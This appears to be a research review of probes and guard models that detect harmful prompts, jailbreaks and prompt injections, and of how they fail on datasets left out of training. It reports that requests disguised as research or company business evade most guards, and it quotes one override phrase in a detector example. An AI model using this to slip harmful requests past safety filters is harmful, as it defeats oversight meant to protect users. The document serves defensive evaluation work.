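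Pairing the formats removed most of the errors, but the second probe also had an easier test. Devbunova tested it on a held-back fifth of the four collections it was trained on, whereas two of those collections were new to the first probe. The second probe could therefore have scored well by learning to recognise the four sources. Its perfect score on MuTual makes this plausible, because the opening line of a conversation usually has little in it to show that it comes from a test. Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation.

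She also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers built to test models. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use. If the second probe was supposed to learn whether a prompt is part of a test, it misclassified every prompt from the first new sources it was tried on. However, the prompts arguably read like real requests, so "ordinary use" could be a reasonable answer.

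## Testing on a dataset that was left out of training

Each probe that Wang and colleagues tested was trained on only one collection of harmful prompts, so it could easily learn what was peculiar to that collection. Training on many collections should help, because a phrasing typical of one is less useful across all of them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, tested probes trained this way. He combined 18 public datasets, together containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful texts are direct requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, and the rest are mostly ordinary e-mails, questions and instructions.

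### Two ways to split the same data

Fomin's probes are logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the user's message. He first evaluated them by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled texts randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With this split, all but the smallest datasets have texts in both training and testing.

The leave-one-dataset-out test splits the data by source instead. For each dataset Dᵢ from D₁ to D_K, it trains a new probe on all the others and tests that probe on Dᵢ. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same system prompt, which left K = 17, so one run of the test requires 17 probes. The table shows the AUROC from each method.

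| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, probe error rose from 0.004 to 0.088, a factor of 22. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.910 on left-out datasets, no better than the 8-billion-parameter model. The leave-one-dataset-out scores are slightly inflated because Fomin chose each model's layer by accuracy on the left-out datasets.

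Fine-tuned text classifiers show a similar gap. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three attack types left out of training. In the random split, 70% of the test texts shared their first 50 characters with a training text.

### Which datasets the probes failed on

Six of Fomin's datasets come with an official test set, so he could compare a probe trained on the same source with one that was not. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B at the default threshold of 0.5.

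| Dataset | Share harmful | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (e-mail) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (prompt injection) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (prompt injection) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

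The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, so its small gap could be due to chance. The other gaps range from 1 to 25 points, and a developer could not have predicted from the near-perfect cross-validation scores which datasets would be hard.

Datasets of the same kind also gave very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The probes differed from each other on InjecAgent, which contains attacks planted in the output of software tools that an AI agent uses. The Llama 8B probe caught 98.9% of these attacks and the Qwen 2B probe caught none.

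False alarms varied as much, with the Llama probes flagging 0.4% of Dolly's ordinary instructions but 17.4% of the Enron e-mails. The test itself may have caused some of the Enron errors. Two of the prompt-injection datasets contain e-mails, nearly all of them with attacks. With Enron left out, most of the e-mails in training were harmful, and a probe could have learned that e-mail is a sign of attack. A deployed probe would train on Enron too and would be less likely to make this mistake, so a leave-one-dataset-out score can understate a probe's performance when the left-out dataset is the only harmless dataset in its format.

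The probes did much worse at a strict threshold. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of the texts in the harmless datasets, the probes caught 46% of direct harmful requests, about 20% of jailbreaks, about 20% of injections in e-mails, code and tables, and 12% of password-extraction attempts. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, the company's account of the work, describes the false-positive rate as too high for the probe to work alone and recommends using the probe as part of a larger detection system.

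### A classifier that names the source

Fomin's classifiers for identifying which of 18 datasets a text came from were 89.1% accurate on the activations the probes used and 96.6% accurate on a transformed version of activations from an earlier layer. Random guessing would be 5.6% accurate.

This matters because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless texts. Given the sizes of the datasets, a rule that always identified a text's source correctly and applied that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time without checking for an attack. The rule could not label texts from a left-out dataset.

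Still, recognising the source can't explain the whole gap. Half the texts in Jayavibhav are harmful, so recognising that a text comes from it doesn't help predict the label, yet accuracy fell by 25 points when that dataset was left out of training. Across five datasets that mix both classes, the average gap was 12.5 points. Probes must therefore also learn patterns that separate the classes only within one dataset. Some of these patterns may be shortcuts, such as a template that one dataset's attacks share. Others may reflect the dataset's own definition of an attack, as in the hate-speech datasets whose annotators followed different rules. The leave-one-dataset-out test counts the resulting wrong predictions as errors in both cases.

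### The retention score

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features the probes relied on. This network converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all the numbers are zero. Each number in the new list is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or Python code.

He trained a probe on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the datasets in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

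rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

This is the share of its weight that the feature keeps when the dataset it depends on most is left out. Suppose there are three datasets, and one of them, C, consists of attack e-mails that all start with a subject line.

| Feature | Weight with all three | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
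| Subject line | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Both features have the same weight in the probe trained on all the datasets. But the subject line predicts harm only because of dataset C, so its weight drops to nearly zero when that dataset is left out of training.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

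Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful texts as on harmless ones. A developer who checked only whether a feature was more common in harmful texts would have kept them. One of the six lost 97% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out of training.

However, a feature with low retention isn't necessarily spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, but it also contains almost all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly detected those attacks would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, just as one that recognised Mosscap's fixed system prompt would. A feature can also have high retention without detecting harm. If language models had written most of the harmful texts in several datasets, a feature that responded to their style would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out.

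### Removing the shortcuts changed almost nothing

If the 14 shortcuts caused the gap, a probe without them should do better on left-out datasets. Fomin removed them, and average AUROC on the datasets that contain both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. He concludes that other features carry the same information, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

The result doesn't rule out shortcuts as a cause of the gap. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and Fomin looked for shortcuts only among the 50 with the largest weights. If 30 features respond to e-mail formatting in slightly different ways, removing one leaves 29 that still respond to it. But the result does mean that the 28% figure can't be used to estimate how much of the gap is due to shortcuts.

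He also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that fail on new sources. The table groups two similar ones and shows the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Set shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
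| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −0.5 and −1.0 |
| Remove the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Reweighting cannot add harmless e-mails to training data that has none. The second remedy raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9 on another.

In the last and most informative remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, then trained the probe on what was left. Recall on one set of attack e-mails rose by 21 points, but recall on InjecAgent fell by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect on average accuracy. Fomin infers that the activations encode the source and the harmfulness of a text in partly overlapping directions.

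AdvBench is entirely harmful and Dolly is entirely harmless, so harmfulness itself helps to distinguish the two datasets. A method that removes everything useful for telling them apart will therefore remove some of the signal the probe needs. An adjustment during training can't fix this, but collecting harmful and harmless texts from the same source would.

### Ranking the scores of 17 probes together

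Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated AUROC. A dataset with only one class has no harmful–harmless pairs, so it has no AUROC. He therefore put the scores from all 17 left-out datasets into one ranking. Each dataset's scores come from a different probe, so given the sizes of the datasets, about 98% of the pairs compare scores from different probes.

Combining scores from different probes can make good probes look bad. Suppose probe A is tested only on left-out harmful texts and scores them 0.6, but would score harmless ones 0.1. Probe B is tested only on left-out harmless texts and scores them 0.7, but would score harmful ones 0.95. Each probe would rank all harmful texts above harmless ones, but the combined ranking puts A's harmful texts below B's harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.

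Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give a real example with four classifiers trained on different parts of one dataset. The classifiers' separate AUROCs averaged 0.92, but pooling their scores gave an AUROC of 0.80. The 2018 paper *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* reports that averaging separate AUROCs removes this downward bias. Averaging only works if every test set contains both classes.

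Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, identify one cause of the bias. Leaving out harmful examples raises the share of harmless ones in the training set, which tends to lower the classifier's scores on the examples left out. Leaving out harmless examples has the opposite effect. When they tested logistic regression on random data by leaving out one example at a time, the average AUROC was 0.23 instead of 0.5. This effect should be small in Fomin's experiment because he gave the two classes equal total weight in training, but the probes' scores can still differ in level for other reasons.

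His results allow only a rough estimate of the effect of pooling. For the probes trained on autoencoder features, the average AUROC within the mixed datasets was 0.867 and the pooled AUROC over all datasets was 0.838. That 3-point difference may not be due to pooling alone, because the two figures cover different texts and the probes had slightly different settings. Pooling cannot explain the accuracy losses of 17 to 25 points on individual datasets, since each involves one probe and one threshold. It probably explains some, but not all, of the 8-point gap in AUROC on Llama.

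A fixed set of harmless texts, kept out of training in all 17 rounds, would settle the question. Each probe could score those texts as well as its left-out dataset, so every comparison would be between scores from the same probe.

An operator has to choose one threshold for all traffic, so differences in score level between sources are also a problem in practice. The threshold that gave the best F1 on a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

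### One harmful dataset or many

Fomin tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B with AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly left out of training, and so did Wang and colleagues. Their results allow a rough comparison between one source of harmful prompts and many. The table shows the share of each dataset that the probes flagged.

| Harmful training data | Training labels | Dolly (harmless) | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
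| ForbiddenQuestions only | at most 800 | 5.8% | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval only | at most 800 | 14.0% | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Many datasets | about 100,000 | 0.4% | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The probes trained on many datasets caught more harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement. The false-alarm rate measured on Dolly may be slightly too low. Fomin found that some prompts appeared word for word in more than one of his harmless datasets, so copies of some Dolly prompts may have stayed in the training data when he left Dolly out.

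The number of labels also differs more than 100-fold, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Variety is the more likely explanation, because Wang's probes already made almost no errors on new prompts from their own sources.

The other differences between the studies make the HarmBench result especially hard to interpret. Wang's HarmBench scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a version with 200 prompts, while Fomin used 400, including some that come with a passage of context. Recall also depends on which token the activations come from. When Fomin used the last token of the formatted prompt instead of a token a few positions earlier, recall rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a set of attack e-mails.

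Another of Fomin's experiments suggests that the large gain on AdvBench depended on one closely related dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations, and each was in the training data when he tested the other. When he left out both, their combined recall fell from 71% to 45%. Weighting the two datasets in the same proportions gives Wang's single-source probes a combined recall of 12% or 36%, depending on the training dataset. So without a dataset closely related to the test data, training on more than a dozen others gave only moderately better recall than training on BeaverTailsEval alone.

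Leaving out a whole category lowered accuracy much less elsewhere. Accuracy fell by only 1 point when Fomin left out both jailbreak datasets together instead of one at a time, and by less than 1 point for the three datasets of injections in e-mails, documents and tool output. Accuracy on those datasets was already only 60% to 70%, so training on the related datasets had not been helping much.

### What the training data has to resemble

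A developer who knows that variety helps still has to choose which datasets to add. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released prompt-injection detectors and examined the training data of two. Most of the fifteen are small fine-tuned text classifiers, and they screen what an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and bank records.

One of them, PIGuard, had trained on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into e-mails, tables and code. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA injections, even though Liu tested it only on attacks absent from its training data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tools, it caught 2.1% of injections.

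PIGuard's training data also happened to include 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool output. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it when the surrounding material was new.

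Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both sets of tool output, catching 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of those in the shop database. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five public datasets that contain such attacks and found none of the benchmarks' attack texts. But Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA. These results suggest that developers should choose training data in the format the filter will read, and that more attacks in another format are a poor substitute.

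A probe can also transfer poorly to attack methods left out of its training. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to the same 300 harmful requests, so the methods did not differ in topic. They trained probes to predict whether each prompt would get a model to comply. When training included all the methods, accuracy was above 80% for three of five models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. When they left out one of the ten most successful methods at a time, average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

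Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Their result doesn't show that a probe for harm would fail in the same way. All 300 requests are harmful whichever method disguises them, and the reasons an attack succeeds may vary more between methods than the signs that a request is harmful do.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin added a classification instruction after each prompt, changing the model's input rather than the training data. They ran the leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets and three models. The names of the classes made little difference to AUROC but mattered at a strict threshold. The table shows the average change in points over nine datasets with harmful texts.

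| Model | AUROC: "A" and "B" | AUROC: "malicious" and "benign" | Recall at 1% false positives: "A" and "B" | Recall at 1% false positives: "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.6 | +3.8 | −8.4 | +19.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +2.7 | +3.2 | +17.6 | +24.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | +1.2 | +0.6 | +4.2 | +4.5 |

AUROC can be misleading here. On HarmBench with Llama, it rose from 0.81 to about 0.90 with either pair of names, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 24% to 45% with the meaningful names and fell to 5% with "A" and "B". David and Fomin warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, but the meaningful names did better than "A" and "B" on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

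On Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence about the ocean after the prompt left AUROC almost unchanged, so the gain there is not simply due to having more text. On Gemma, the same sentence raised AUROC by 1.3 points.

To explain the improvement, they calculated the direction from the average harmless text to the average harmful text separately for each source of attacks. On Gemma, these directions were nearly at right angles without an instruction, with an average cosine of 0.18 (1 would mean identical directions), but the cosine rose to 0.90 with a classification instruction. With the instruction, a direction calculated from the other sources separated a left-out source from harmless text with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without it. This would explain why a probe trained on several sources can fail on a new one, and why the instruction helps.

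But the explanation doesn't fit Llama, whose AUROC rose more than Gemma's in the same results. David and Fomin say Llama had little to gain because its shared direction already had an AUROC of 0.93 without any instruction. With the meaningful names, the Llama probe's average recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 31% to 51%, so it still missed about half the harmful texts from datasets it had not trained on.

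## Large guard models on prompts outside the public benchmarks

Fomin trained probes on about 100,000 labels, and they still missed many attacks from datasets not used in training. But a probe can only reweigh activations that another model has already computed, while training a guard model changes the model itself. Some guard models were trained on more than a million examples. If classifiers failed on new data mainly because they had too few labels, these models should do much better.

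*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

### Nine guards on 145 new prompts

Young wrote the new prompts himself. He disguised a harmful request as research in 47 of them and as company business, such as a security test, in 28. The rest include emotional pleas, attempts to override the model's instructions and borderline questions. According to his labels, a guard should flag 135 of the prompts and pass the other 10.

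He gives separate scores for nine of the ten guards. The last two columns of the table are estimates of recall, based on his totals for harmful and harmless prompts and on the assumption that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. Because of that assumption, the recall on new prompts could be off by up to 7 points.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (estimate) | Recall, new (estimate) |
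|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 49 | 23 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 25 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

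Accuracy is misleading here because harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one. A guard that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 32 points with no loss of ability. The smaller share of harmless prompts accounts for nearly all of the 26-point drop in accuracy for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. It doesn't account for Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model's recall (the share of harmful prompts it caught) fell by about 61 points. Recall also fell by 47 points for WildGuard and 39 for the larger Granite model.

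Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for new attacks because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. That small drop is weak support for the recommendation, because the guard's accuracy was low to begin with. It caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a quarter of all the harmless ones. In 11% of its replies, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

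### Overfitting, contamination or harder prompts

Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public attacks, which use explicit requests and familiar role-play templates, and so may miss the same intent in business language. A narrower possibility is contamination, meaning that the public test prompts were in the training data, though Young says he can't prove this. He also acknowledges that the new prompts may be a different kind of prompt from the public ones.

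One of Young's prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline pleads for a refund because a grandmother has died. The borderline questions include which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young's error rates imply that he labelled at least nine of the ten borderline questions as harmful. A guard that passes such prompts may be applying its own policy correctly. For example, the policy that Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, published for Qwen3Guard covers violence, crime, self-harm, privacy and several other areas, but has no category that covers the refund request.

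The guards erred on 97% of the prompts disguised as company business. When nearly every guard from six developers contradicts a label, either the guards have the same weakness or the label is doubtful. Some of these prompts are requests for harmful help, such as getting a competitor's employees to reveal secrets at a trade show. Others look like questions a security manager would ask. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another, but the guards may have been built to apply a different standard.

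Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for texts whose harm depends on context. Young mentions only safe and unsafe verdicts when he describes the scoring, but his new prompts are the kind that Qwen3Guard might label controversial.

Differences in policy probably affected the public scores too. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard has a category for attempts to override a model's instructions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists all six categories of the original Llama Guard model, and none of them mentions such attempts. A community copy of that model caught 4.5% of the harmful prompts in Young's study.

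Harder prompts and disputed labels therefore explain part of the drop, and overfitting may well explain much of the rest, but Young's data can't show how much each contributes. Testing the guards on newly written requests in the old, explicit style would help check for contamination, since a guard that had only memorised the public prompts would fail on them. Testing them on public requests reworded as company business would help show how much the framing alone matters.

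### Training-set size and transfer

The training sets of guard models differ in size by a factor of more than 200. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on three-quarters of their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the training-set sizes of several later guards and provides a second test of 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Of these prompts, 57% are unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones use an attack strategy such as hiding the request in code. The table shows the training-set sizes alongside results on both tests.

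| Guard | Training examples | Accuracy on Young's new prompts | F1 on TRACE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | about 10,500 | not given | 39.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 10,500 | 27.6 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10,500 | 29.7 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron 8B | 514,617 | 24.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.19 million | 33.8 | 88.4 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 1.91 million | not tested | 91.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 2.80 million | not tested | 88.3 |

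On Young's prompts, the number of training examples did not predict accuracy. Qwen3Guard had 113 times as many training examples as ShieldGemma 9B but got only six more of the 145 prompts right, a difference that could be due to chance. Nemotron had 49 times as many and did worse than both ShieldGemma models.

On TRACE, guards with large training sets scored higher than those with small ones, but seven guards are far too few to separate the effect of training size from those of age, underlying model and policy, which all change with it. The three guards trained on about 10,500 examples scored below 73, the F1 of a rule that flags everything, while the four trained on more than half a million scored at least 86. The guards with small training sets date from 2023 and 2024, and those with large ones date from 2025 and 2026 and use newer underlying models. The guard with the largest training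 set did not score highest.

TRACE is also an easier test of transfer than it may seem. All its unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a public benchmark, and all its safe ones from WildChat, so a classifier could again predict most of the labels from the source alone. Several people also worked on both YuFeng-XGuard and S-Eval.

The totals overstate how much relevant data a guard was trained on. English prompts, the kind Young tested, make up 8.3% of Qwen3Guard's training data, or about 99,000 examples. The rest are chatbot responses or prompts in other languages, many of which Qwen produced by machine translation. Earlier Qwen models wrote many of the prompts and supplied most of the labels by voting. Their votes matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9.

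Qwen took precautions against shortcuts by generating minimal pairs for some harmful prompts, such as a question about making a cake to match one about making a bomb. But these pairs don't obviously teach a guard to notice a harmful purpose behind a respectable one, which it must do to classify Young's prompts correctly.

More labels also can't settle what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard 8B scored an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat when its "controversial" label counted as unsafe and 82.8 when it counted as safe. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the same change lowered the score from 91.4 to 76.0. Qwen reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better setting for each. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 Qwen reports for PolyGuard.

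Guards transfer just as unevenly between attack types. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a range of guards on nine kinds of jailbreak and found that the same guard could stop nearly every attack of one kind but miss nearly every attack of another. Guards that did well on jailbreaks collected from the web often failed on harmful questions in Bengali or on attacks spread over several messages. Some of this reflects what a guard is for, since one that detects jailbreak wording will find little in a plain question in Bengali. Still, a guard's average score across attack types is a poor predictor of how it will do on a new type.

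### Five thousand examples in place of the full training set

Training one model on different amounts of data can isolate the effect of labels, which comparing finished guards can't do. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of WildGuardMix, a large public safety dataset. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the correct label for each example, and it wrote an explanation of the label. The guard learned to write such an explanation before giving its verdict.

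The table shows the average F1 over nine tests, five of prompts and four of responses. The scores for 500 to 5,000 examples are averages over four random samples.

| Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

The curve is flat after 5,000 examples. Its early part is steep partly because Sreedhar and colleagues trained every model for five passes through its data, so models with fewer examples also got fewer weight updates. When they instead made 50 passes through 500 examples, the score was 0.828, the same as with 2,500 examples and five passes.

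They conclude that guards that reason need fewer examples than guards that don't. But they didn't train a non-reasoning guard on 5,000 examples, so they can't compare the two at that size. A non-reasoning guard scored 0.832 with the full training set, and it too might have reached that score with fewer examples. The reasoning guard's examples also gave it more information than labels alone, because they included explanations. These averaged about 300 tokens, although cutting them to one sentence didn't change the average score with the full training set.

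Splitting the nine tests by source shows the effect of the extra examples. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained guards on Aegis 2.0, which allows the same comparison in the other direction.

| Training data | Tests | F1 with 5,000 examples | F1 with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | From the same source | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| WildGuardMix | From other sources | 0.848 | 0.843 |
| Aegis 2.0 | From the same source | 0.792 | 0.851 |
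| Aegis 2.0 | From other sources | 0.854 | 0.845 |

With both datasets, training on the full set helped only on tests from the same source. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the large one for Aegis comes mainly from a single test of responses. But examples beyond the first 5,000 showed no sign of improving performance on tests from other sources.

The other benchmarks still resemble the training data. They contain mostly familiar kinds of harmful requests and responses, all in English, and Llama already scored 0.774 on the whole collection before any training. From 5,000 examples, the guard mainly learned to apply a standard of harm that public benchmarks largely share. Learning this standard from so few examples saves work for a developer who wants a guard of this kind, but none of the tests resembles Young's disguised requests.

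Adding a different kind of training example helped more than adding more of the same kind. On tests where the guard had to apply an unfamiliar written policy, it scored 0.871 when trained on 5,000 examples and 0.878 when trained on the full set. Adding data from a collection of 1,080 dialogues about keeping a chatbot on its assigned topic raised the score from 0.871 to 0.893. Those dialogues include their own rules about what is allowed, so they gave the guard practice at following rules it hadn't seen before.

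### Guards that read a written policy

An ordinary safety classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from labelled examples. If the policy changes, the developer must relabel the data and train again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy along with the text to be judged. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on cheating and use it the same day without labelling any posts.

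Llama Guard, an early step in this direction, takes a list of harm categories as part of its input. To train the model to use the list, Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". The text stayed the same, so only the change to the list accounted for the new label.

Having the policy in the prompt can matter more than training on many labels. On the unfamiliar policies in the NVIDIA study, WildGuard, which can't take a policy as input, had an average F1 of 0.688. Llama 3.1 8B was not trained as a safety classifier, but it scored 0.788 with the policy in its prompt.

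OpenAI's models do depend on labels, but not ones for the developer's task. OpenAI modelled them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many judgments it used.

On public tests, the 20-billion-parameter model scored close to guards with very large training sets. Its F1 was 79.9 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on OpenAI's own moderation dataset, compared with 82.8 and 81.3 for Qwen3Guard 8B at its more lenient setting. On the TRACE prompts it scored 87.0, between Nemotron and Qwen3Guard. These comparisons are rough because each team chose the policy text for its own models.

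In a harder internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than the overall score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors on them were independent, a score of 46% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each.

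OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It gives no scores for those classifiers, so it is unclear how large their advantage is or whether it would hold on prompts from a different source. A developer facing a new harm lacks both the number and the quality of labels needed to train one, and OpenAI recommends the policy-reading models for that case.

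Large guard models are also limited by how much computing they need. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. For areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant texts, then sends only those to the larger model, Safety Reasoner. The small classifiers still need labelled examples to learn from, and any harmful text they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner.

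## Learning curves from 32 to one million labels

NVIDIA's reasoning guard stopped improving after about 5,000 examples, but the underlying model already did fairly well on the benchmarks before training on any of them. To find out how many labels a classifier needs, researchers need a dataset on which it starts near chance, and enough labels to follow the learning curve until it flattens. Wu and Wei, of the University of Washington and Anthropic, built six such datasets, each with at least a million labelled examples. They used between 32 and a million labels to train probes on 20 open models.

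### What word counts score on public data

Wu and Wei also ran probes on 26 publicly available safety datasets, including the 14 on which word counts alone reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00. In the word-count test, they didn't divide texts from the same conversation or template between the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a conversation or template it had trained on. With only 32 labels, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 datasets. With the largest training sets the data allowed, at most 31,623 labels, it scored between 0.898 and 1.000.

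Results on data like these only weakly support the claim that a few dozen labels are enough. If a learning curve starts at 0.95, more labels can add at most 0.05, so they look nearly useless even if they would help on a harder test. Vocabulary may also explain the high start, though less so on datasets where word counts score only 0.70. Wu and Wei didn't audit the data behind LEC's 15-label result, but its safe and unsafe messages came from different sources, so word counts would probably do well there too.

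The word counter, however, learned from far more than 32 labels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a word counter trained on fewer labels had an AUROC on toxicity data of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,082. A word counter can use only the insults it saw in training, whereas a language model's activations already represent different insults in similar ways, so a probe can generalise from a few of them. A probe that scores 0.90 with 32 labels has therefore probably gained something from the language model, though this may just be the ability to recognise a topic or a tone.

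*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that a detector relying on vocabulary can score harmless requests as likely attacks. Its word-based detector of prompt injections gave high weights to words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "system". It assigned an injection probability of 0.717 to a harmless request to explain the danger of the phrase "disregard your system prompt", and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

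### Requests that share most of their words

Wu and Wei built all six datasets from minimal pairs to make vocabulary less useful. For the general-harm dataset, they collected 183,660 harmful requests from 31 public sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Claude rewrote each request as a real person might type it, then wrote a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, "How can I make some counterfeit money?" became "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". In its twin, "stage money" replaces "twenty pound".

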